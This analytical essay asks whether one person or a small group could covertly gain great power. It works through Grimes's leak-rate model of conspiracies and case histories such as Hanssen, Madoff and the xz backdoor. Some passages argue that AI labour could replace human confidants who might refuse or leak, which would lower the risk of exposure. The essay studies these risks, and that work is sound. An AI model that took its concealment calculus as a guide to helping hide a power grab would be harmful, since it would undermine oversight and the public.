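# Whether One Person Could Secretly Gain Great Power, and Why Small Groups Go Wrong

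## What undetected influence means, and why power has needed other people

Covert influence is an effect on what other people do or believe when they do not know about the act, who did it, or why. A forged letter or a planted news story can have this effect. Most instances are small, but researchers who study catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or more, care about the large ones. They ask whether a lone individual could gain great influence over the world without anyone noticing, and why small groups with great capabilities sometimes misuse them. A lone individual here means someone whose plan no other human knows, even if that person uses tools or unwitting helpers. A small group is a few people, usually under 25, who make decisions together and in practice answer to nobody outside the group.

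The two questions meet in the matter of helpers. Nearly every large undertaking has needed them, and helpers can refuse, or talk.

### Influence and power

Political scientists often start from Robert Dahl's definition in *The Concept of Power* (1957), that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably. By his definition, a policeman who sends drivers down a side street has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would do that anyway.

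Dahl expressed this as a difference between two probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x if A takes some action, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A does not. A's power over B is then M = p₁ − p₂. Dahl's example is a student with a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If a threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in 100, M is 0.98. If a polite request leaves it at 1 in 100, M is zero, and the teacher has no influence by that means. The measure does not depend on what A intends, so a forger whose letter starts a war has influenced the war even if the forger never wanted it.

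Influence can be a single event, whereas power in a stricter sense is a lasting ability. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. Power is concentrated when very few people can get their way despite everyone else's resistance. An unknown person could change history once without coming close to having that kind of power.

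### What can be hidden

American officials distinguish between clandestine and covert operations. A clandestine operation hides the action itself, while a covert one hides the sponsor and may leave the action visible, as Pasquale and Johnson explain in *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument* (2019). Defense Department doctrine makes the same distinction, according to the Congressional Research Service. Covert influence in the broad sense includes both. Pasquale and Johnson report that in the 1990s the CIA hired a public relations firm, the Rendon Group, to turn opinion against Saddam Hussein. The firm supposedly fed false stories to British journalists who did not know where they came from, so people in London read the articles without knowing who had paid for them.

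People can see an act and who is doing it without seeing its purpose. Othello knows that Iago is talking to him, and about what, but he thinks Iago is his friend. Philosophers disagree about which kind of hiding makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys their views. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that the target must be unaware of the influence and unable to become aware of it easily. Radim Belohrad holds that the manipulator hides their real intentions and displays different ones. Both views face the objection that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and still seems to manipulate. Gregory Whitfield answers that it is enough if the manipulator could plausibly deny the intention, though it is hard to see what the teenager could deny. The objection counts against defining manipulation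 by hiddenness, but not against the idea of covert influence, because nagging is open pressure.

The distinction matters because different kinds of search expose acts, the people behind them, and their purposes. An auditor who counts the stock may discover an act that nobody suspected. An investigator who starts from a known event can trace it back to the person responsible. A hidden purpose is harder to establish because the evidence for it lies in private letters, confessions or later conduct, and an auditor may find every entry in order. Outside discovery means exposure by someone who was never part of the secret, whether an auditor, a victim or a journalist.

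The person behind undetected influence may be unknown or very well known. Dahl imagined a company whose president announces policies that the top officials obey at once. Every one of those policies turns out to have come from the head of the sales department, whose power nobody outside the president's office would have guessed. President George H. W. Bush, by contrast, reportedly authorised the CIA to spend up to $100 million on creating the conditions for Saddam's fall. Everyone knew that an American president had money and agents at his command, but this use of them was secret. An insider who misuses access that an organisation gave legitimately falls between these cases, because colleagues know the insider's job and often the access too.

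Evidence about powerful people who keep secrets is weak evidence about whether an unknown person could secretly gain power. A president starts with a budget and a staff used to obeying, while an unknown person would have to get both without being noticed. Journalists and rivals also watch a president, but not an unknown person.

### Measuring a case

We can compare cases as different as a spy's and a swindler's by their reach, concealment and duration. Reach is how many people changed what they did or believed, and by how much. Concealment depends on who did not know and how hard anyone searched. A secret that survived an audit is better evidence of skill than one that nobody looked for. Duration has to be measured separately for the secrecy and the effect, because a forged treaty might fool its readers for a month and move a border for a century.

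These measures cannot be combined into a single score. Dahl could get each of ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought no one could say which had more power without being willing to treat the two groups of students as comparable, and he added that 49 undergraduates are not equivalent to 49 senators. Likewise, a spy who misleads one head of state and a fraudster who robs ten thousand savers cannot be ranked on a single scale. One case clearly outranks another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

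Records can also make the wrong person look influential. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by how closely the outcomes of bills between 1946 and 1954 matched each senator's votes. A senator who guessed what the majority would choose and voted with it would have ranked first, which Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. Solving it requires observing what each senator did before the vote. Dahl doubted that many such observations existed even for the Senate, whose work is unusually public, and they are scarcer still for a hidden adviser. Anyone who claims that such an adviser steered a government has to establish what the adviser did beforehand and what the government would have done anyway.

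### Why rulers have needed other people

In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wondered at how easily the few govern the many, given that the many are stronger. He concluded that governors have "nothing to support them but opinion". People obey because they think the government serves the general interest or that its rulers have a right to power, and beliefs about the right to property add to its support. Hume thought this was true even of despots. A Roman emperor might rule unarmed subjects by force, but he had to win over his own guards.

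Hume argued that a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone. One man's bodily strength reaches only a little way, so what people fear is the others who will carry out his orders. Those others cannot all obey out of fear of him, because he would then have only his own strength to frighten them with. Hume treats the hope of reward in the same way, since nobody looks for favours from a man whom nobody yet credits with authority. *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (Hannah Arendt Center, 2013) discusses a passage in which Hannah Arendt extends the point to totalitarian regimes, where even a ruler whose chief instrument is torture needs a secret police and its informers.

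*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents a formal model of this dependence, now known as selectorate theory. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In an autocracy, it may be the officers or party members with the standing to install and remove leaders, and the winning coalition is often a handful of powerful people.

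In each round of the model, the leader divides a budget between public goods, which benefit everybody, and private goods, which go only to coalition members. She keeps what is left. A challenger then proposes a different division. To win, he must pull the leader's support below W and gather at least W supporters.

The size of the coalition determines which kind of goods the leader benefits from providing. Suppose she has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. With a coalition of 10, she can give each member $100 instead, and they prefer the cash. With a coalition of 100, she can give each member only $10, and they prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to members when the coalition has 50 people.

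Loyalty also depends on the size of the selectorate. Coalition members who defect to a challenger can't be sure of a place in the new coalition, and in the model their chance of getting one is W/S. If a leader needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 20, a defector has an even chance of being in the next coalition. If she needs 10 out of 1,000, the chance is 1 in 100, so she can pay her supporters much less and still keep them loyal. A leader keeps the most for herself when she draws a small coalition from a large selectorate, but she still has to keep W people content.

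The way dictators fall suggests that these few supporters matter a great deal. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of fall was clear, regime insiders removed 205 and popular uprisings removed only 32. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally in office, such as Stalin, so it misses some of the leaders who controlled their allies most completely. Svolik argues that such leaders take power from their allies in steps, and that the allies, unsure whether a revolt would succeed, let each step pass until they can no longer resist. Secrecy within the inner circle makes this easier. Svolik therefore argues that committees with fixed rules and regular meetings protect the allies, because they make a grab for power visible. He expects personal autocracy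 to be rare but to recur in every kind of dictatorship.

Selectorate theory has serious critics. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the selectorate and the coalition are hard to identify, let alone measure, where no effective institution governs how power changes hands. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the statistical method behind the theory's main tests suffers from omitted variable bias, which arises when an analysis leaves out a relevant cause and credits its effects to something else. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who helped develop the theory, later presented an improved measure in *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022). In tests on 30 measures of government policy, it generally outperformed eight standard indicators of regime type. The dispute is about how much coalition size explains, and it does not undermine the weaker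 claim that no ruler has governed without a coalition.

Hume and the political scientists had open rule in mind, but a person who works in secret does not need anyone to accept his authority. He can use people who do not know what they are doing, as the Rendon Group reportedly used journalists. That works only for tasks that look innocent to whoever performs them. Other tasks require confidants, any of whom could leak the secret. Size adds to the difficulty, because whoever runs a very large undertaking has to persuade its workers that what they are doing is at least acceptable. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon takes 1.5 million to run.

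AI labour might reduce this need. Arendt allowed one exception to her rule, "robot soldiers". Dean Ball (2026), who leads a policy research team at OpenAI, argues that states may soon be able to project force, raise revenue and run a bureaucracy with fewer willing people. AI labour could also replace confidants, so fewer humans would have to know about a plan.

### Cases that never come to light

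Successful secret influence is hard to study through history because schemes that were never detected don't appear in the record. This bias is called the missing-cases problem. Suppose a country has 100 secret schemes, half of them careless and half careful, and investigators uncover nine in ten of the careless ones and one in ten of the careful ones. The record will contain 45 careless schemes and 5 careful ones. A historian who takes it at face value will conclude that there were 50 schemes and that nearly all were careless, when there were twice as many and half were careful. The record would look exactly the same if there had been 500 careful schemes and investigators had caught one in a hundred of them.

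Small accidents can decide which cases enter the record. During the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, a helicopter crashed in the compound and left clear evidence of who had carried out the raid. Pasquale and Johnson think it plausible that without the crash the United States could have kept its role deniable. None of this is a reason to guess that many people secretly hold great power, because a lack of known cases is as consistent with there being none as with there being many.

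Experiments largely avoid this problem because the researcher creates the hidden influence and so knows of every instance, including those no participant noticed. But the stakes are usually low and the effects brief. Mathematical models can show how the risk of exposure grows with time and with the number of people who know. But they depend on a leak rate, the chance per year that one person who knows a secret reveals it, and the obvious way to estimate that rate is from secrets that leaked.

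A well-documented case proves that something is possible and shows how it was done, but not how often it happens. Its details may also be unreliable. Pasquale and Johnson decline to vouch for their own Iraqi examples because so much about them remains secret. Statistics on fraud or espionage show how often detected cases occur and how long they usually take to detect. Researchers have tried to estimate the share of cases that go undetected in only some fields, including fraud.

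Incidents with deployed AI systems are the most direct evidence of what one person can do with present tools, but they cover only a few years, and they too are known because someone noticed. Scenarios and forecasts go beyond recorded events and are only as good as the reasoning behind them. The evidence on small groups has an additional bias in the opposite direction. Disasters lead to inquiries and books, while historians have little to write about a committee that held a dangerous capability for decades and behaved well. A collection of group failures therefore cannot show what share of such groups fail.

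## Mathematical models of how secrets leak

Anyone who needs confidants has to estimate how long they will stay quiet. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) provides the best-known mathematical model for this. David Robert Grimes, then at the University of Oxford, wanted to test popular beliefs in enormous cover-ups, such as a faked moon landing by NASA. His formula works for a group of any size, so it also gives figures for a handful of people who share a plan.

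### From one person's leak rate to a group's

Grimes assumes that people who know a secret mostly want to keep it, that a single leak is enough to expose it, and that nobody else discovers it independently. A leak can be deliberate, such as whistleblowing, or accidental, such as releasing the wrong document. N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the yearly rate at which each of them leaks it.

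In a given year, one person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If people leak independently of one another, all N of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them leaks is therefore

h = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes uses h as the hazard, the yearly rate at which exposure strikes a secret that has survived so far. He treats exposure as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that arrive at random and independently, like cars at a traffic light. With a constant hazard, the chance of exposure by year t is

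L(t) = 1 − exp(−t × h).

For small groups, h is very nearly N × p, so doubling either the number of people or the number of years roughly doubles the risk.

### Estimating the leak rate

Nobody can observe p directly, so Grimes worked backwards from three secrets that came out. He assumed that by the time of exposure the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Setting L to 0.5 makes the hazard ln 2 / t, and solving for p gives a lower bound:

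p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N).

One case was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. With 30,000 people and six years, p is 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1 in 245,000 per person per year. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service watched the course of syphilis in African American men in Alabama and withheld penicillin once doctors knew it worked. Using 6,700 people and 25 years, Grimes calculated p as 4.20 × 10⁻⁶. The last was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, which Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in its laboratory, made public. With 500 people and six years, p is 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 4,100, which is 60 times the PRISM figure.

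Grimes deliberately chose head counts that are too high. The 30,000 is the NSA's whole staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. For a given leak, a higher N produces a lower p, the estimated chance that any one person leaks. Grimes wanted to show that a large conspiracy would fail even under assumptions that favor the conspirators.

Although the formula implies that a faked moon landing would almost certainly be exposed, it gives small conspiracies very little risk of exposure. Over ten years, a group of ten people has a 0.04% chance of exposure at the low rate and a 2.4% chance at the high rate. For a thousand people, the chances are 4% and 89%. At the low rate, a group of up to 1,257 people can keep its risk below 5% for ten years, but only a group of up to 125 can do so for a century. Ross calculated in *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2022) that 100 people at the low rate would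 take about 7,327 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure.

### The correction and the 2021 follow-up

Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as their members die, but he mistakenly put the number of people still alive at year t into the formula for a constant hazard, as if the group had been that small all along. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40, the calculated chance of exposure rose to 38% after 29 years and then began to fall, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, posted on the journal's website three days after publication. Grimes accepted the point the same morning.

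In March Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the hazard as it changes:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The curves for shrinking groups now level off instead of falling. The results for groups of constant size, including the ten-person and thousand-person figures above, are unchanged. The correction puts the 5% threshold for a one-off event at about 1,328 people within ten years. The original threshold was about 650 people but had no time limit, so the two aren't directly comparable. For any given shrinking group and period, the corrected risk is higher.

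*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applied the corrected formula to claims that the pandemic was a hoax or a plot, and let N grow as more scientists studied the virus. A cover-up by 52,765 employees of public health bodies would reach an even chance of exposure after 171 weeks, or after 50 weeks if the researchers were included.

This time Grimes counted in weeks instead of years, which affects the results because h is a probability and can never exceed 1 per unit of time. When time is counted in years, even an unlimited number of conspirators would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. That is why 714,000 drug company employees took 3.17 years in the first paper, while 886,640 took only 45 weeks in the second. Using N × p as the hazard would remove the ceiling, raise the thousand-person figure at the high rate from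 89% to 91%, and barely change the ten-person figures.

### How far to trust the leak rate

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the head counts were guesses and that none of the cases involved a group of 10 or 20. In the discussion nmrqip had opened, Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, defended the three estimates as better than none. The economist Richard Tol replied that three observations were too few to support any conclusion.

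The inflated head counts matter more for small groups than for the large ones Grimes had in mind. They make people look more discreet than they are, which is a cautious assumption when arguing that large conspiracies fail but may understate the risk that small ones leak. Only 28 FBI agents did the microscopic hair analysis at the centre of the forensics scandal. With N = 28, the formula gives a leak rate of about 0.0044, so Grimes's "high" rate is not an upper limit, and the ten-year risk for a group of ten rises from 2.4% to 35%.

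The missing-cases problem, which Hagen (2022) raises against Grimes in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, tends to make p too high instead. Ross adds that undetected conspiracies may have stayed hidden because their members faced harsher penalties or chose their confidants better. Grimes conceded that relying on exposed cases might inflate p, but he thought his high estimates of the number of conspirators more than made up for it, and he noted that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is another exposed case, so it can't settle the matter. Ross doesn't see how an experiment could settle it either, because it would need dishonest participants who felt little guilt and would have to threaten them with ruin if they talked.

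Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee secret. Grimes counted from 1947, when withholding penicillin became indefensible, but the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years lowers the Tuskegee leak rate to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, below the rate Grimes used as his best case for conspirators. Hagen concludes that nobody can dismiss a conspiracy of several thousand people merely because it would have had to stay secret for four decades. The formula is consistent with this, since at Grimes's low rate 6,700 people would have about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. However, Tuskegee is a poor example of secrecy, because the researchers published their results in medical journals.

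A leak may also fail to expose anything. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Hagen recounts that little happened until Snowden produced documents. Grimes therefore estimated the rate of leaks that people believed, which must be lower than the rate at which people talk.

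The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Ross points out that someone who has kept a secret for ten years is more likely than a newcomer to keep it for another ten, and that conspirators can threaten one another into silence. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a rival model of concealment in Britain's National Health Service, makes both the size of the group and its members' silence depend on incentives. A coalition recruits only as many people as it needs to succeed, because each further member adds to the risk of discovery but not to the chance of success. An amnesty for members who confess can then make members the most likely source of exposure. In this model, prosecutors can raise the leak rate and conspirators can lower it, so a constant p is at best an average.

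### Discovery from outside

Grimes left discovery by outsiders out of both papers. He anticipated the objection and replied that including it would only make conspiracies fail sooner, which would strengthen his case. That is a fair answer for a moon-landing hoax, but for a lone individual, the omission leaves out most of the risk of exposure.

Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, observes that none of the three people who revealed the secrets in Grimes's own cases had been a conspirator. Snowden discovered the surveillance and objected to it. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service, and Whitehurst found the FBI's bad forensics while checking other people's work. Hagen qualifies this by noting that all three worked inside the institutions, where they were better placed than a stranger to notice something. But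 if none of them was party to the secret, Grimes measured how quickly colleagues discover wrongdoing, and it makes little sense to divide that rate among the conspirators.

Helpers who don't know the plan don't belong in N, although any of them may notice something odd and ask about it. Dentith and Hagen both object that Grimes counted everyone in an organisation as a conspirator, when most of them might not know what they were working on. Grimes answered that keeping people in the dark this way fails in science because other researchers check the results. His answer is reasonable for published data that any competent rival can test, but outside researchers don't check a private plan.

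If outsiders find the secret at a rate d per year, independently of any leak, the chance of exposure within t years becomes 1 − exp(−t × (h + d)). Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.1. Two of Grimes's cases imply a total hazard of about that size, 0.12 a year, but both are exposed secrets from large institutions, so they are weak evidence about other cases. Measured times to detection for fraud and spying are a better guide. The table gives the chance of exposure within ten years.

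| People who know | Leaks only, low rate | Leaks only, high rate | With outside discovery, low rate | With outside discovery, high rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.24% | 63% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 63% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% | 63% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% | 65% | 96% |

For ten people at the high leak rate, the chance of exposure rises from 2.4% to 64%, with nearly all of the risk coming from outsiders. A group would need about 430 people at the high leak rate, or about 26,000 at the low one, for leaks to match an outside rate of 0.1. If Grimes's rates are roughly right, someone with only a few confidants gains little by cutting them out. AI systems that did the confidants' work and never talked would lower the risk of leaks, but an auditor could still find the missing money.

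### Scale against secrecy

The outside rate probably rises as a scheme grows, because a larger effect usually leaves more records and more victims, and gives more people a reason to investigate. Suppose each person affected has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of noticing the effect and tracing it to its source. A scheme that affects ten people has about a 1% chance of exposure over ten years. One that affects a thousand has a 63% chance over the same period, and one that affects 100,000 reaches an even chance in less than four weeks. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk of exposure can limit the size of a scheme even when one person runs it alone and nobody else can betray it.

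The limit is looser when the people affected have no reason to investigate. A thief who takes a penny from each of a million accounts may attract less attention than one who empties a single account, and a false belief does its holder no obvious harm. The risk of exposure therefore grows with how noticeable the effect is and how easily someone can trace it. The number of people affected is only a rough guide to either.

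The philosopher David Coady, whose argument Hagen develops, notes that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their aim. At an outside rate of 0.1 a year, a plan that needs one year of secrecy has about a 10% chance of being exposed too soon, compared with 63% for one that needs ten years. A lone individual could therefore accept a much higher yearly risk for a quick, irreversible act than for influence that has to stay hidden for decades.

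## Case histories of individuals with hidden influence

In Grimes's formula, everyone who knows a secret is equally likely to leak it, but in practice whether a secret stays hidden depends a lot on the person's job and whether anyone checks their work. The nine people below, one of whom may have been several people, worked in fields from espionage to satellite communications.

### Insiders whom colleagues trusted

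Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976. He sold its secrets to Moscow on and off from November 1979 to February 2001, when the bureau arrested him two months before he had to retire, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003). He handed over thousands of pages, some on nuclear war planning. He also exposed dozens of people secretly helping the United States, and Moscow executed at least three of them (Stars and Stripes, 2022). Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow in the same years, betrayed some of the same people, so they might have died even if Hanssen had kept quiet.

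Hanssen's job gave him most of what he needed. He searched the FBI's computerised case files for secrets to sell and used them to follow the hunt for him, according to Route Fifty's *FBI shakes up security in wake of IG report on spy* (2003). He even communicated with his handlers through an FBI telephone line and answering machine, which the Los Angeles Times' *Blind Mole Hunters* (2003) cites as an example of the bureau's slackness. Deseret News reported that two years after his arrest, agents still could not immediately tell when someone had read their sensitive files.

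Robert Hanssen worked almost alone. His wife caught him early and he confessed to a priest, but neither reported him, and he never told his handlers his name. The FBI knew there was a spy but spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only in 2000, after a former Russian intelligence officer sold it material from the KGB's file, including a recording of Hanssen's voice.

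Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba for about 16 years. The Washington Times (2003) dated the first suspicion of her to 1994, but investigators could not prove anything and she went on passing secrets. George Tenet, then deputy director of central intelligence, later presented her with a certificate of distinction, and a photograph of this appears in the Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005). During the investigation, the head of the FBI's Cuba unit described it to Hanssen, a trusted colleague. Policymakers read Montes's work, so besides passing secrets she could influence what the government believed about Cuba. How much she did so is hard to say, because an honest analyst might have reached many of the same conclusions.

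The financial industry trusted Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, and wealthy people competed to invest with him. He was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When it collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, but the money they had paid in and lost was closer to $20 billion. For perhaps 13 of the scheme's 20 or so years, his firm made none of the trades it reported, according to ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says*.

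The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, received substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff from 1992 onwards. According to Accounting Today, it missed his fraud in about five examinations and investigations. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his account number at an independent clearing agency, whose records would have revealed the missing trades, and expected them to catch him. They never checked, and Benefits Canada reports that he was "astonished". The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that improper ties had influenced the examiners' work.

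Madoff needed accomplices in his office. *The Madoff Case* describes a locked floor where a handful of clerical employees and a single programmer ran the fraud. In fact there were at least two programmers, because a jury convicted two in 2014, along with three other employees. None of them gave him away. During the financial crisis, his clients asked to withdraw more money than he had. He confessed to his sons, and they reported him.

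### Research that shaped medical guidelines

Doctors seldom see the raw data behind the guidelines they follow, so a researcher with false data can change the treatment of patients worldwide. Don Poldermans, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led the DECREASE trials, which suggested that beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, protect patients during surgery. European and American guidelines recommended starting many patients on the drugs before an operation. *Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade to prevent perioperative death* (Bouri, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2013) called the DECREASE trials the "bedrock" of the evidence for this recommendation. Poldermans also sat on the European Society of Cardiology's committee for practice guidelines.

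Investigators at Erasmus found that results in one of the trials did not match patients' medical records. Cardiovascular Business reports that the hospital dismissed Poldermans in 2011 for violations that included using fictitious data. He expressed regret but said he had not acted deliberately.

Bouri and colleagues then pooled only the trials they still considered reliable. MDedge gives the totals as 162 deaths among 5,264 patients who received beta-blockers and 129 among 5,265 who received a placebo. They estimated that beta-blockers increased deaths by 27%, or about six extra deaths per thousand patients, whereas the DECREASE trials had suggested that the drugs reduced deaths. Most of the patients came from one large trial, POISE, and defenders of beta-blockers argue that it used too high a starting dose. The total death toll is even less certain, because it depends on how many patients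 received the drug only because of the guidelines.

Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, was a leading researcher on hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that doctors infuse to restore blood volume. Investigators implicated at least 88 of his studies, according to MDedge. Journals retracted dozens of them because he could not show that an ethics board had approved the work and he had probably faked some of the data.

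Reviewers disagree about whether Boldt's studies hid any harm. Retraction Watch's *Does scientific misconduct cause patient harm?* (2013) compares two reviews. One, by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reached the same findings with or without Boldt's studies. In the other, Zarychanski and colleagues examined 38 trials, seven of them by Boldt. After excluding his trials, they found that the fluid raised the risk of death by 9% (95% confidence interval 2% to 17%) and of kidney failure by 27%. If they are right, one man's trials helped to hide a danger to critically ill patients. An internal investigation found no evidence that Boldt had harmed the patients he treated himself.

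Evidence against both men was available early. A 2008 review in *The Lancet* reported that the apparent benefits of beta-blockers came mainly from trials with a high risk of bias. The data on Boldt's fluid had looked invalid since a dissertation in 2004, according to Anesthesiology News' *The Boldt Affair* (2013). His retractions began only in 2010, after readers noticed that measurements in one of his papers varied implausibly little. The influence also continued after the exposure, as the guidelines on beta-blockers still stood in July 2013, about 20 months after Erasmus had dismissed Poldermans.

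### Invented identities online

An insider relies on the trust that people already place in an institution, but on the internet, a stranger with enough patience can build trust from nothing.

A woman who called herself Zhemao posed as a scholar on Chinese Wikipedia and invented a good deal of Russian history. She began in 2010 with false stories about a corrupt Qing dynasty official and moved on to Tsar Alexander I in 2012, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based online magazine. She wrote mainly about a real rivalry between two medieval Slavic states, which helped make the battles and aristocrats she invented believable. She used several accounts and created or edited about 200 articles, IFLScience reports, and editors fear that her inventions spread to other articles.

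A novelist known as Yifan exposed Zhemao's hoax, according to a VICE story quoted in Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*. In June 2022, he was researching a book when he came across her article on the Kashin silver mine, which had supposedly employed more than 40,000 slaves and freedmen. He tried to trace her references and found that some did not exist. Zhemao apologised and said that she was a housewife with a high-school education. No one else seems to have known what she was doing. Her hoax lasted more than a decade partly because readers who believed in a fourteenth-century silver mine lost no money and suffered no other harm they would notice.

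Whoever ran the "Jia Tan" account offered to help the volunteer who maintained xz, a small piece of compression software used in many Linux systems. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes more than two years of diligent, useful work, after which Jia Tan had the authority to approve changes. Jia Tan then added a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran the software.

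Jia Tan may have been a team. Other accounts had complained on the project's mailing list about slow updates and pressed the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. The Intercept (2024) found that these users had no online presence beyond the list and then disappeared. But Zhemao ran several accounts by herself, so complaints from several accounts don't prove that more than one person was involved. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) searched the project's history for clues to the attacker's identity and employer, but nobody has publicly tied the account to a named person.

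Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024, about five weeks after the first tampered release, while investigating why logins on a test machine had slowed slightly. In a message quoted by TechTarget, Freund wrote that few Linux distributions had adopted the tampered releases, and that those had done so mostly in pre-release versions. The backdoor therefore had almost no effect. If the tampered releases had reached ordinary servers, whoever controlled the account could have entered a great many of them.

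### Known people and hidden decisions

Wealthy people and heads of companies can act in secret without a false identity. Barre Seid, a Chicago manufacturer then about 90, gave $1.6 billion to a nonprofit run by Leonard Leo, who had advised President Trump on Supreme Court nominees. It is the largest known gift to a political advocacy group in American history, according to *Inside The Right's Historic Billion-Dollar Dark Money Transfer* (Perez, Kroll and Elliott, 2022).

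Seid gave his electronics company to the nonprofit Marble Freedom Trust before the company was sold, instead of donating the proceeds afterwards. Democracy Now! reports that lawyers estimated this avoided up to $400 million in taxes. Such groups do not have to name their donors. The trust's founders kept it secret for more than two years, and its name appeared in no public database of business, tax or securities records, according to reporting quoted by Election Law Blog. Leo knew about the gift, and the lawyers who arranged the transfer must have known too. *Leonard Leo used Federalist Society contact to obtain $1.6B donation* (2023), from House Administration Committee Democrats, reports that Eugene Meyer, director of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, had introduced Seid to Leo in the hope that Seid would give to the society. Meyer may not have known that the introduction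 would lead to this gift.

Reporters revealed the gift in August 2022, using documents that included a tax form CNN obtained from the Internal Revenue Service. The form showed that the trust had already given more than $200 million to other conservative organisations. The money is hard to trace further because, as ProPublica explains, the recipients are often groups that disclose little themselves. The $1.6 billion shows how much the gift could buy, but its effect on any election or court ruling is unknown. Leo, rather than Seid, now directs the spending.

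Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs Starlink, a satellite internet service that Ukraine's army came to depend on after Russia invaded in 2022. Reuters reported in July 2025 that around 30 September 2022, Musk had told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas Ukraine was trying to retake, including Kherson. In the Reuters account, reprinted in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later took the town.

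The soldiers knew at once that they had lost their connection, but not whether a fault, sabotage or something else had caused it. Ukrainian officials telephoned the Pentagon and learned little. The order stayed out of the press for almost three years, although several people at SpaceX must have known about it. The account relies on three people whom Reuters did not name. SpaceX called it inaccurate without saying what was wrong, and Musk had written a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". Another reason for some caution is that Walter Isaacson had earlier written in a biography that Musk switched off Starlink coverage around Crimea, and later conceded that this account was flawed.

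Something similar happened in October 2026, when Ukraine's access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, slowed sharply. In a letter to Musk, senators on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) wrote that the restrictions had hampered the drones that defend Ukrainian cities. President Zelenskyy said that civilians had died as a result, according to Mint's *Russia-Ukraine war*.

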